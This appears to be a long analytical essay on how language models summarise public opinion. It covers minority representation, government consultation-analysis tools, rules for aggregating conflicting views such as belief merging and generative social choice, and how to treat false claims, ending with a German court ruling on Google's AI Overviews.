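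The two definitions, feeling outnumbered and writing an outlier opinion, pick out mostly different people. On tariffs, only about 18 of the 1,000 opinions met both, and chance alone would produce about 12. That estimate is based on the 108 outliers and the roughly 110 people who felt outnumbered, a figure calculated from the published overlap. One outlier argued that tariffs help to restart conversations about race, but the person who wrote it did not feel outnumbered. Another person felt outnumbered but wrote that it was too early to tell whether the tariffs would help, which many others also thought.

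Neither definition covers the usual meaning of a political minority, which is the smaller side in a dispute. The tariff method identified outliers within each side, so a typical supporter would not count as an outlier even if supporters were rare. The experiments therefore do not show how well models represent the smaller side.

### How large the gaps are

DeliberationJudge's training data combined ratings from 1 to 5 with comparisons that the researchers had stretched to run from −1 to 7. One rating point therefore equals 0.125 on the judge's scale of 0 to 1. The largest gap, 0.08, is about two-thirds of a rating point, and a gap of 0.04 is about a third.

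An average gap of 0.08 could mean that every minority opinion scored slightly worse than majority opinions, or that about one in six fell from the top rating to the bottom one while the rest did as well as the majority. The second pattern would be more serious, because the summary would have left some people out entirely.

The judge may have produced part of the gap. Its representativeness scores correlated with people's at 0.47 on the ten questions in its training data and at only 0.20 on two new questions. If its training data contained few unusual arguments, it may fail to match such an argument to a summary that rewords it. It may also have learned that hesitant writers tend to give low ratings, and people who felt outnumbered often wrote hesitantly. Comparison with the random groups cannot rule out either fault, because those groups contained about the same mix of opinions as everyone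 else.

The judge could also make a real gap look smaller, because an uncertain judge tends to give scores close to the average. The study reports no human ratings of how well the summaries represented these minorities, so the true size of the gaps is unknown. Researchers could test the judge by adding a missing opinion to a summary and checking whether that opinion's score rises to the majority's level.

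Even a perfect judge would find some gap for the outliers, because a short account of how AI has changed 1,000 lives can reasonably leave out a respondent who used it to help with fermenting kombucha. The models were also asked for an overall summary, with no mention of minority views.

### More opinions and other models

The researchers gave 18 models between 10 and 300 opinions on each question and averaged the judge's scores on all four dimensions. The average rose until the models had about 100 opinions, then levelled off. They conclude that models make poor use of larger sets. But the judge compared each summary only with the opinions that went into it, so a level score also means that a summary of 300 opinions served its contributors about as well as a summary of 100 did. The average doesn't show whether the additional opinions included rare arguments that the models missed.

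In tests of GPT-5 Mini and Qwen3-30B on lists of 500 and 1,000 opinions, the order of the opinions made no consistent difference. Opinions near the end scored about as well as those near the beginning.

Choosing another model would not have closed the gap either. For each of the 18 models, the average gap for outliers across the ten questions was between 0.031 and 0.040. The models' overall scores were 0.55 to 0.62, which correspond to ratings of about 3.4 to 4.0 out of 5.

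### What counts as a fair summary of opinions

According to Aghaebe and colleagues, early researchers of fairness in summarisation examined whether summaries reflected the social groups in the source. Later work covered the opinions themselves. In both cases, researchers can compare each group's or opinion's share of the source with its share of the summary, but the result depends on whether they assess summaries individually or together.

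*Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi, 2025) distinguishes summary-level fairness, which is whether each summary represents the different views fairly, from corpus-level fairness, which is whether a set of summaries does so as a whole. Suppose ten products each have equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. One system gives 70% of the space to praise for five products and 70% to criticism for the other five. Its errors cancel out across the ten, but someone buying one product still reads a skewed summary. A second system gives 60% to criticism every time. Each of its summaries is closer to an even split, but together they make all ten products look worse than they should.

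Li and colleagues trained models to improve on both levels and reported better results than earlier methods. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) changed only the prompt. Psychologists have found that people reason better about frequencies, such as "seven out of ten reviewers", than about abstract probabilities. Huang and colleagues found that framing the task in frequencies also made models' opinion summaries fairer, especially in larger models. Aghaebe and colleagues caution that smaller models may not extract the frequencies reliably, so their summaries could rest on wrong counts.

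### Tools that governments use

The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 replies. Its Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult to sort the replies. Consult drafts a list of themes for each question, officials revise the list, and a language model then assigns each reply to one or more themes. Government Technology's *AI tool helping to save taxpayers' money* reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 replies about the water industry in about two hours for around £240.

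Evaluators compare the themes that Consult assigns to a reply with those that a human reviewer chooses. If Consult assigns A and B and the reviewer chooses A, B and C, precision is 1, coverage is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. The evaluators then average F1 over all the replies. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, report on its first live use, a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. A government press release, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, gives scores for the water replies, and the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a consultation on disability benefits:

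| Consultation | F1, Consult and a reviewer | F1, two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | 0.81 (from an earlier evaluation) |
| Water industry | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 |

In the benefits evaluation, the reviewers started from Consult's choices and changed those they disagreed with. This may explain why the last two rows show more agreement between Consult and people than among the people themselves. Suppose two reviewers each leave 80% of the replies unchanged, independently, and never make the same change. Each then matches Consult on 80% of the replies, but they match each other on only 64%. Consult would have the higher agreement score without being more accurate than either reviewer. The two benefits scores also come from different phases, and officials revised the themes in between.

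For replies that came through a campaign website, the benefits evaluation does compare Consult and both reviewers in the same phase. Consult's F1 with the two reviewers was about 0.46 and 0.42, and the reviewers' F1 with each other was about 0.48. In the next phase, Consult's F1 with a single reviewer rose to about 0.86. A jump that large suggests the score depends heavily on the set-up, perhaps including the list of themes.

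Government Technology reports that, on the water replies, Consult agreed with "one or both" of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. These rates are not directly comparable, because Consult had two groups it could match and each group had only one.

A high average also reveals little about rare views. If 1,000 replies each make one point and a tool misses an argument that ten of them make, its F1 can still be 0.99. The Incubator for AI also tested whether Consult ranked themes in the same order as the reviewers did, but it left out of this test any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of the replies to a question. In a consultation with 100,000 replies, that could exclude an argument made by 4,900 people.

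### Reasons that were not on the list

The Scottish evaluation shows more clearly how views disappear. Both Consult and the reviewers could label a reply "Other" if it gave a reason that was not on the list. The reviewers used this label 793 times and Consult only 47 times. In 32% of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given". In those cases, Consult had recorded people who gave an unlisted reason as having given none.

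Reviewers sometimes used "Other" for general negativity, or because they had overlooked a theme on the list, so the label didn't always mark a lost argument. But they later reflected that Consult had identified most of the missing themes in its first, longer list. Those themes were lost when the list was shortened, and the tool rarely detected that they were missing when it sorted the replies.

Makinson and colleagues found that the rankings of the themes hardly changed after review. But on one question, theme A came first in Consult's count, with 318 replies to B's 277, while B came first in the reviewers' count, with 329 to A's 250. A minister who asked for the public's main reason would have received a different answer depending on which count was used.

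In the benefits consultation, reviewers found an unlisted theme in only 4.5% of replies. The rate was 4.41% for people with a disability or health condition, 4.39% for those without, and 5.80% for those who preferred not to say. The list therefore does not seem to have neglected disabled people in particular.

The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) is more informative because it includes a blind test, in which neither the tool nor the human analysts saw the other's work. The tool, which uses Google's Gemini models, found 124 of the analysts' 165 main themes, or 75%. Half of the themes it proposed matched none of theirs, and the evaluation does not show how many of these were inventions, minor points or real themes that the analysts had missed. In live use, where officials started from the tool's list, the proportion of themes it found rose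 to 90%. Starting from the list probably explains some of the rise, but the questions were different and the developers had improved the tool.

The tool also searches for rare themes that may matter to policy, which the department calls "golden insights". It found 90% of the 749 on the final lists, but this figure comes only from live use, where officials checked the lists by reading a random sample of replies. If three people out of 10,000 make an argument, a sample of 200 has only about a 6% chance of including any of them, so officials would rarely notice that the tool had missed it. Human analysts working without the tool have the same problem, because they usually base their themes on 100 to 200 replies. A tool that reads every reply could find arguments they would miss, but the evaluation does not show how often it does.

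All these evaluations date from 2025. The government's page about Consult, *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, still gave the Scottish evaluation as its first result in a copy from September 2026.

### Counting people and weighing reasons

A summary should arguably reflect how many people hold each view. Officials need to know that 620 people support the closure and 370 oppose it, and a summary that gave the care home's ten replies as much space as the 620 would wrongly suggest that the two groups were similar in size. The Incubator for AI excluded themes below 5% partly because it expected them to influence the overall interpretation less than common ones. Counting also limits how much the summariser's own bias can affect which arguments are prominent.

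One reason to keep rare arguments in a summary is that consultations are not opinion polls. People choose whether to reply, so the Department for Transport warns against treating how often a theme appears as the share of the public that agrees with it. The department also says that a more common theme need not carry more weight in a decision, and it prefers wording such as "a dominant view was" to exact percentages. A campaign can also make one argument more common by giving its supporters text to send. If ambulances really cannot reach the care home by another road, that reason is equally strong whether ten people give it or 600 do.

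The council can use numbers to learn what the people who replied want, and arguments to help it decide what to do. A summary can report both, but it cannot include every rare argument. The transport department's final lists contained about 24 rare themes per question, compared with 15 main ones, so someone has to choose which rare themes to include.

In that department's process, officials could remove themes they considered unimportant for policy. These officials know the subject well, but they may work for the department whose proposal the replies criticise. *When Models Disagree* (2026), a paper on the analysis of public comments, cites research showing that sorting people's cases into categories involves contested value judgements, which accuracy scores do not reveal. A pilot by the US health department relies on human review, which moves those judgements to the reviewer.

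Publishing the evidence would let outsiders check some of these choices. In *Traceable by Design*, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) used a language model to analyse 4,322 replies about the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act, and linked every topic it found to an exact quotation. The model found concerns that a fixed list of topics would have missed, including age verification and censorship by payment companies. The quotations let readers confirm that somebody raised a concern, but readers would have to search the original replies to find concerns that the model missed.

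## By what rule should conflicting arguments be combined?

A summary can report each point of a debate correctly and still make no sense as a whole. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cem sit on the council committee that will decide about Mill Street. All three agree that the town should close the street if, and only if, traffic there endangers children (*p*) and drivers have an acceptable detour (*q*). They disagree about *p* and *q*:

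| | *p*: Traffic endangers children | *q*: The detour is acceptable | Close the street? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bob | Yes | No | No |
| Cem | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's position is consistent, but the majority views are inconsistent with each other. A summariser who reports the majority view on every point would write that the committee accepts both reasons for closing the street and agrees that they would be sufficient, but opposes the closure.

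Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that it also affects rules other than simple majority voting. If a rule accepts any combination of individually consistent views, gives everyone equal weight, and settles every statement in the same way, based only on people's views on that statement, it cannot always produce a complete and consistent set of judgements.

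The committee could vote on the premises and derive the conclusion, which would close the street even though two of the three members oppose closing it. If it voted only on the conclusion, the street would stay open, but the committee could give no reason that a majority shares, because Bob objects to the detour and Cem doubts the danger.

A summariser who doesn't have to speak for the committee as a whole can avoid the choice. "Two members accept each premise, but only Ann accepts both" is consistent and complete. The dilemma arises when a summary presents several people's views as one view, as in "respondents felt that".

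### Counting arguments under key points

Bar-Haim and colleagues introduced key point analysis in 2020. BarH, the version of their system that Altemeyer and colleagues tested, picks good short arguments as candidate key points and matches the rest to them. A candidate must be a single sentence of at most 12 tokens and must not begin with a pronoun. BarH then ranks the candidates by their number of matches and deletes any too similar to a higher-ranked one.

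These rules can work against a rare argument. Suppose a nurse at the Mill Street care home writes, "Ambulances can reach us only by this road. Closing it could cost lives." The reply has two sentences, so it cannot become a candidate. The system may then match it to "The closure would make journeys longer" and count it towards a point the nurse did not make. A one-sentence reply, such as "Ambulances would take longer to arrive", could become a candidate, but the system might delete it for resembling the more popular point about journeys.

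SMatchToPr replaces the count with a variant of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. A candidate scores highly if it resembles many other high-scoring candidates, which again favours common arguments. USKPM sets aside any group of similar arguments below a minimum size. It can then add the leftover arguments to the groups they most resemble. This lets the summary cover more of the arguments, but it may put the ambulance problem under travel times.

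These systems process the arguments for and against a proposal separately, so they do not blend the two camps into a false consensus. However, they lose the connections between premises. In the committee's case, the key points about danger and the detour would each get two supporters. These counts would be correct, but readers could not tell from them whether the same two people accepted both points, or that only Ann accepts the whole argument for closure.

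### Merging opinions before writing

Aghaebe and colleagues separate deciding what a group thinks from writing the summary. For the first step, they use belief merging, a method from logic that looks for the overall position that differs least from the individual ones. A language model then only has to put that position into words.

They applied the method to film reviews. A model, Qwen2.5-72B, extracted each critic's opinion of seven aspects: plot, themes, script, performances, visuals, pacing and overall success. A possible overall position *w*, which logicians call a "world", marks each aspect as positive (1) or negative (0), so there are 2⁷ = 128 worlds. If critic *c* gives aspect *j* the score *cⱼ*, between 0 and 1, the distance between the world and the critic is

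*d*(*w*, *c*) = Σ*ⱼ* |*wⱼ* − *cⱼ*|.

Aspects that the critic did not mention are left out of this sum. In general form, belief merging chooses the world that minimises

*D*(*w*) = *f*(*d*(*w*, *c*₁), …, *d*(*w*, *cₙ*)),

where the function *f* combines the distances from all *n* critics. If several worlds tie, the method averages them.

The choice of *f* determines what happens to a minority. Suppose four reviewers approve of three aspects of a film and a fifth approves of none:

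| Positive aspects in the world | Distance from each of the four | Distance from the fifth | Sum of distances | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 12 | 3 |

Minimising the sum of the distances returns full approval, which ignores the fifth reviewer. Minimising the largest distance produces a tie between six worlds, three with one positive aspect and three with two. Each aspect is positive in half of them, so the average is 0.5, or "mixed", on every aspect. This takes the fifth reviewer into account, but none of the five had mixed feelings about any aspect, and the result would be the same if 4,000 reviewers approved instead of four.

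For yes-or-no opinions, the paper's method is exactly a majority vote on each aspect, although the paper presents it as a compromise that avoids majority voting. Its appendix shows that *f* is the sum, with no constraints linking one aspect to another, so the method can settle each aspect separately. Suppose *a* out of *n* critics approve of the script and the rest disapprove. Calling the script good adds *n* − *a* to the total distance and calling it bad adds *a*, so the method calls it good whenever *a* is more than half of *n*.

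Graded scores change this slightly, because an aspect then counts as positive when its average exceeds 0.5. Scores of 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 1 and 1 average 0.64, so two enthusiastic critics would outweigh three mildly negative ones. But the merged result still doesn't record how divided the critics were. The test films had about 94 reviews each, and a 48 to 46 split would give the same result as a unanimous verdict. Only an exact tie produces 0.5, and the prompt that turns the results into sentences describes every value as 0 or 1, although the paper's main text also mentions mixed evaluations.

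The experiment compared this method with Fusion-of-N, in which the model reads all the reviews and combines them itself. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries from 0 to 10 on several criteria. One of these, contrast preservation, is whether a summary shows that some critics praised an aspect while others criticised it:

| Model writing the summary | Fusion-of-N | Belief merging |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.18 | 6.42 |
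| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 |

Aghaebe and colleagues emphasise that belief merging made the results more stable across models. The two Llama models improved greatly, but from a very low level. For the film *The Words*, both responded to the reviews with programming code or instructions instead of a summary. Seven short statements are much easier to summarise than 94 reviews, so the gain may have little to do with how merging handles disagreement. GPT-5, the strongest model in the test, preserved less contrast after merging, and the study tested no newer model.

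Even the scores above 6 are hard to trust. A model that receives only one verdict per aspect has no information about whether the critics disagreed on that aspect. For *The Words*, Qwen3 4B wrote that the film had vivid visuals and compelling performances but a disjointed plot. The paper's note on this summary is "Clear contrast", but the contrast is between aspects of the film rather than between critics. GPT-4.1 may also have confused the two. Aghaebe and colleagues inspected the summaries of 50 films themselves and found the same pattern as in the scores, but they knew what each method was meant to achieve.

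Belief merging can in principle include constraints, such as the committee's rule that the street should close if and only if *p* and *q* are both true. This constraint rules out the inconsistent majority position and leaves four possible worlds. The worlds matching Ann's, Bob's and Cem's positions each have a total distance of 4, and the one that rejects everything has a total of 5, so merging doesn't choose between the three members' positions. Averaging the tied worlds gives 2/3 for *p*, 2/3 for *q* and 1/3 for closure, and rounding these figures produces the inconsistent majority position again. The committee would need another way to break the tie.

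### Several statements in proportion

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that produces a "slate", a short list of statements that may contradict one another, instead of a single position. With *n* participants and *k* statements, each statement represents about *n*/*k* participants.

The system uses a language model for two tasks. It predicts how highly a given person would rate a given statement, and it writes statements that a group would rate highly. It then builds the slate as follows:

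1. Find a statement that some group of *n*/*k* people would all rate as highly as possible, judging by the least satisfied member of the group.
2. Add the statement to the slate and set aside the *n*/*k* people who like it most.
3. Repeat with the remaining people until the slate has *k* statements.

If the model performed both tasks perfectly, the slate would satisfy a condition called balanced justified representation. It requires a way of matching people to statements, about *n*/*k* to each, that leaves no large group ignored. A group counts as ignored if

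- it has at least *n*/*k* members,
- all of them would rate some other statement at a level θ or higher, and
- all of them rate their own matched statement below θ.

Of the 1,000 replies about Mill Street, 620 support the closure, 370 oppose it and ten come from the care home. Suppose the slate has five statements, each representing 200 people, and everyone within a camp thinks alike. Supporters then get three statements and opponents get one, which leaves 20 supporters, 170 opponents and the ten care-home staff to share the fifth. The system chooses the fifth statement to please whoever in that group likes it least, so it may well be vague.

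The opponents get a clear statement of their view, and the slate roughly reflects the balance of opinion. The care home has no such protection, because a group of ten people out of 1,000 is guaranteed its own statement only if the slate has at least 100 statements. The guarantee is also loose for large minorities. Up to 199 of the 370 opponents could end up with a statement they dislike, because the guarantee only covers groups of at least 200.

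Fish and colleagues tested the system on abortion policy. They collected detailed opinions from 100 people in the United States, and GPT-4o helped to distil these into five statements. Three favoured abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal access in hard cases. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each one in the way that gave the highest average rating. They did the same with five statements that GPT-4o had written after simply reading all the opinions:

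| Result | Slate from the system | Slate from a plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| People whose statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 | 78 |
| People whose statement captured it less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Average rating (0 to 6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Largest group that preferred a statement from the other slate | 5 | 9 |

The last row applies the test for ignored groups, and a violation would need a group of at least 20. Neither slate came close, although the researchers could check only the ten statements that people had rated. The system's slate did better on every measure, but the differences are small. Much of its success seems to come from offering several statements and matching each person to the one that suits them, which the plain prompt also did. The main positions on abortion are also well known, and GPT-4o could probably have described them without reading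 any replies, so a dispute about a local street would be a harder test.

The guarantee depends on predictions that are good but far from perfect. GPT-4o's estimates of people's ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. When two real ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest that, as a safeguard, participants vote on the slate and on one another's statements, and that the organisers adopt the slate only if the votes reveal no ignored group.

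*Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), a sequel with the same main title, replaces the fixed number of statements with a word limit. It also proves a weaker guarantee that still holds when the model makes errors and weakens gradually as the errors grow. With a limit of *B* words, a group can claim a statement of *c* words if it has at least *cn*/*B* members. In a 100-word summary of the Mill Street replies, a 20-word statement needs the support of at least 200 people. The ten care-home staff could claim one only if the limit were at least 2,000 words.

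The new rule also divides the space in proportion to support. If nine people hold an opinion and one holds the opposite, their opinion gets nine-tenths of the words. In tests on drug reviews and an online debate about improving a city, the new system, which also used GPT-4o, did better than four alternatives on satisfaction and proportionality.

OpenAI partly funded the original study through its Democratic Inputs programme, which supported ten teams. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, reviewed the programme and found that the projects shared several largely unspoken assumptions. They encourage other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry.

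### One statement that people revise

A slate shows where people differ, but a group that has to act together may want a text that all its members can sign. The Habermas Machine is a Google DeepMind system designed to write one. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure for combining individual opinions into a group statement. About five people each write a short opinion in private. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each person would rank them. The system uses these predicted rankings to hold a simulated election, then shows the group the leading statements. The participants rank those themselves and write criticisms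 of the winner. The models use the criticisms to draft revised statements, and the group votes again.

The election uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. A statement that beats every other one wins. If none does, the method compares chains of victories, measuring each chain's strength by its narrowest victory. Near-copies of a statement do not split its vote, which matters when a model has written all the statements.

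The method gives everyone an equal vote, but it does not require broad support. If three of five members rank the same statement first, it beats every rival by at least three votes to two, however much the other two members dislike it. Any protection for the minority must therefore come from the drafts and criticisms. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that a different voting rule could amplify minority voices. A predecessor of the system tried a range of rules, from one that weighed everyone's preferences equally to one that considered only the most dissatisfied person. Belief merging involves a similar choice between minimising the sum of the distances and minimising the largest distance. Such rules compare how strongly people feel, so participants can gain influence by exaggerating.

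In the main comparison, 75 groups saw one statement from the machine and one from a human mediator. The mediators were participants, not professionals, whom the researchers had trained and promised a bonus for winning statements. Neither side revised its statement in this test. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements included the minority's view.

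In other experiments on the revision stage, participants preferred the revised statement to the original in 64 to 68% of cases. In a control experiment, they also preferred revisions that used their criticisms to revisions that ignored them, so the extra time they had spent does not explain the preference for revised statements.

To measure the minority's influence, the researchers used embeddings to place every opinion and every statement on a line from disagreement to agreement. They then estimated the weight *m* in

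position of the statement = *m* × position of the minority + (1 − *m*) × position of the majority.

The average minority made up 29% of its group. Its weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, slightly more than its share. On a scale where the majority's position is +1 and the minority's is −1, this moves the statement from 0.42 to 0.28. The minority's criticisms therefore seem to have influenced the revised statements.

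This measures position, though, not reasons. "Opinions differ, and both safety and convenience matter" would score near 0, which implies a minority weight of about 0.5, without giving any argument from either side. The position of a person's text also explained only about 41% of the variation in how far that person said they agreed or disagreed. To find out whether minority arguments survive, someone would have to list the arguments in the opinions and check whether they appear in the statements.

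Groups were less divided after using the machine. In one set of experiments, the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%, while groups that only read one another's opinions showed no such change. Groups moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, even though the statements leaned slightly towards minorities. Among discussions that had started with disagreement, the majority side grew in 29 to 32% and the minority side in 20 to 26%. The researchers found no link between this shift towards the majority and how often people saw statements favouring it. They obtained similar levels of endorsement and agreement in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to reflect the UK population.

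All these results come from the team that built the system, and the groups had at most five voting members. The models were versions of Chinchilla, which is far behind current systems. The Chinchilla versions did better than a prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and more modern model at the time, so the special training mattered. The study doesn't show how newer models would compare. The 2026 follow-up attributes most of the success to the simulated election rather than the drafting.

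Critics have mostly questioned the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several of these objections, including Volpe's argument that aiming for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself. On Volpe's reading, Habermas did not treat consensus as the purpose of discussion. The paper also cites Palomo Hernández's view that the choice of target, training data and voting rule already contains a view of what deliberation is for. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the study's statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships that make deliberation democratic.

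Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this. They reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as the outcome of a fair process without agreeing with all of it. That defence is plausible, but if people approve of a statement because it reports their disagreement fairly, a high rating is not evidence that they found common ground.

Scale is another open problem. The researchers expect the method to work for hundreds of people with newer models, which can process many more opinions at once. But *Habermolt* (2026) notes that participants would still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops, so human attention limits how far such a system can grow.

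### Fitting the rule to the task

A council that wants to learn what residents think can use key points with separate counts for each side, or a slate, instead of a single position. It should also ask how many people accept all the premises together. The committee that decides about Mill Street needs a single position, with reasons. It should choose between voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion before anyone knows the result, because whoever chooses the procedure afterwards also chooses the outcome. Neighbours who have to live with the decision may gain most from a statement they can criticise and revise.

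None of these rules reliably preserves the care home's argument. Minimising the largest distance would give weight to its ten staff, but it would give the same weight to one person who had misread the question. A rule based only on people's positions cannot distinguish these cases, because they differ in the reasons behind those positions. Someone has to check the reasons, in this case whether ambulances really have no other road.

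## Should a summary repeat, correct, soften or refuse false and harmful content?

Suppose again that Joan Pratt did tell the author of the Mill Street letter that cars injured 60 pupils, and that police records show six. A summariser who knows about the records can handle the figure in four ways:

| Policy | What the summary could contain |
|---|---|
| Report it with attribution | "The author cites the campaigner Joan Pratt, who says that cars injured 60 pupils last year." |
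| Report it and add a correction | The same sentence, followed by "[Police records show six.]" |
| Soften it | "The author cites a campaigner's concerns about injuries to pupils." |
| Leave it out | "The author argues that traffic endangers children." |

None of these sentences is false, but only the correction tells readers that the author relied on a doubtful number.

### The case for each policy and its cost

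Attribution is the least work for the summariser, who has to understand the letter but doesn't have to investigate the street. Nobody could check every figure in 10,000 consultation replies before summarising them. Attribution also treats all authors alike, and readers who know where a claim came from can look into it themselves. The main drawback is that the summary may spread a false number to many people who would never have read the letter.

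A correction lets a councillor see what the author argued and judge the proposal on six injuries instead of 60. It is even more useful when a claim has spread. If 300 of 1,000 replies repeat Pratt's figure, officials need to know that many residents believe it and that the records contradict it, and they would learn neither if the summary left the figure out.

However, a correction can itself be wrong. Police records cover only reported collisions, and Pratt may have counted children the school nurse treated. "Police records show six" would still be true, but "the real figure is six" might not be. Corrections can also introduce a slant. If a model checks only the claims it flags as suspicious, it may correct one side of a debate more often than the other, making that side look less reliable than it is. Putting the correction in square brackets or a separate note at least shows readers that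 the author didn't write "six".

Softening makes most sense for insults, because a summariser can often keep the accusation and drop the abuse. It may be the worst choice for a false number. Replacing the number with "concerns about injuries" keeps some of its persuasive force but removes the detail that would let a reader check it. The change also makes the author seem more careful than the letter shows them to be.

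Leaving something out is easiest to defend when repeating it would do harm no matter who said it. Suppose the letter gave a driver's home address. Writing "The author says that the driver lives at..." would attribute the address correctly but endanger the driver just as much as the original. Attribution avoids endorsing a falsehood, and a correction fixes one, but neither helps when information is harmful because it is accurate.

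Pratt's figure is not dangerous in that way, so the case for omitting it is weaker. A short summary can reasonably drop it for lack of space. But dropping it because it is false makes the author's reasoning look better than it was. A short note such as "[injury figure omitted because police records contradict it]" avoids this.

Refusing to summarise the letter at all loses much more, because it omits the proposal, the time limit and the moral reason along with one bad number. In a consultation, a rule like that would most disadvantage people who had been misinformed or who write angrily, and their other reasons may be as good as anyone's.

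### The difference that attribution makes

"Pratt says that cars injured 60 pupils" is true if Pratt, a campaigner, says so, whatever happened on Mill Street, so it does not imply that cars did injure 60 pupils. Deleting "Pratt says that" makes the sentence false and makes the summariser the one asserting it.

Those three words are tempting to cut, since they add nothing about the traffic. A faithfulness check such as the test by Rashkin and colleagues may not flag the cut, because the letter uses the figure as evidence.

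The choice of verb also affects whether a summary seems to endorse a statement. "Pratt revealed that cars injured 60 pupils" names the speaker but presents the figure as a fact. "Points out" does the same, and linguists call such verbs factive. "Claims" hints at doubt, while "says" is closer to neutral. A summary in which campaigners "claim" and the council "points out" favours the council, even though every statement has a named speaker.

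Readers may come to believe a claim even when the summary attributes it to a source. In a 1951 experiment, the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles from sources the students either trusted or distrusted. At first, the trusted sources changed more opinions. Four weeks later this difference had disappeared, partly because students who had read the distrusted sources had moved towards the articles' conclusions. They seem to have remembered the content but no longer connected it with its source.

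Later researchers found this "sleeper effect" only under some conditions. A 2004 meta-analysis by Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín found that it was stronger when people learned about the source after reading the message, which is a reason to put the speaker's name first. Even then, a name helps only readers who have some reason to doubt the speaker, and most people who see "the campaigner Joan Pratt" have never heard of her.

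Corrections have a similar limit. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a storage closet, and a later correction said the closet had been empty. Many readers still used the paint and gas to explain the fire, but they did so less when the reports offered another cause. By analogy, "police records show six" may work better than "this figure is wrong", because it gives readers a number to replace 60.

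These experiments long predate AI summaries, but the newer work on product reviews and memory is consistent with them. In the Amazon experiment by Wang and colleagues, what people read first anchored their judgement. A correction is therefore likely to work better next to the claim than at the end of the page.

Many people are exposed to such claims. An opinion piece in CounterPunch cites a Pew Research Center report from June 2026, in which about 60% of Americans said they read AI summaries in search engines and another 10% were unsure. The piece also cites a small study in which many respondents worried about political bias in traditional news but regarded chatbots as neutral. People who think a summary is neutral may be less likely to ask whose claim they are reading.

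### Whose statement is a summary?

On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court I in Germany granted two related publishing companies an interim injunction against Google over AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results (LG München I, 2026). The court had to decide who is responsible when an AI summary gets something wrong.

In January, Google's autocomplete had suggested adding the German word for "scam" to a search for the publishers' online shop. The resulting overview began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. According to the overview, the business lured customers into subscriptions without their knowledge and often changed its name to cover its tracks. The first source listed was a law firm's warning, which was about other companies and didn't mention the publishers.

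Google argued that it was only displaying information from other websites and had not adopted it as its own. On that view, it would have to act only after someone reported an obvious violation of the law, as with ordinary search results. The court disagreed for several reasons:

- The overviews answered the question in their own words, arranged the material under their own headings and advised readers what to do.
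- Some of the claims appeared on none of the linked pages.
- Google could compare an overview with the pages behind it, without having to contact the people who wrote them.
- The publishers could not have sued those websites over claims that the websites had never made.

Google's lawyers also argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The judges replied that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with more research. They compared users to people who read only a newspaper's front page, and pointed out that the overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

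For summaries of opinion, the most important part of the ruling concerns customer reviews. Google pointed to complaints on review sites about unfriendly customer service and subscriptions paid for but not received. The court held that reviews by unknown users did not show that the accusations were true, and that Google had made the accusations its own by formulating new statements from them. "One reviewer wrote that nobody answered the phone" is a different statement from "the company cannot be reached by phone", although the court did not have to decide whether the first would have been lawful. Describing the business as "often perceived" as a scam was too vague an attribution to make the overview lawful.

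The judges treated the charge of dubious practices as an opinion. German law protects opinions broadly, even harsh or ill-founded ones. But the judges banned this one because it rested on a connection with other companies that Google could not substantiate. They also gave it less weight because it came from an algorithm and so did not express anyone's conviction. By that reasoning, a moral verdict that a model adds to a summary has weaker protection than the same verdict from a person who believes it.

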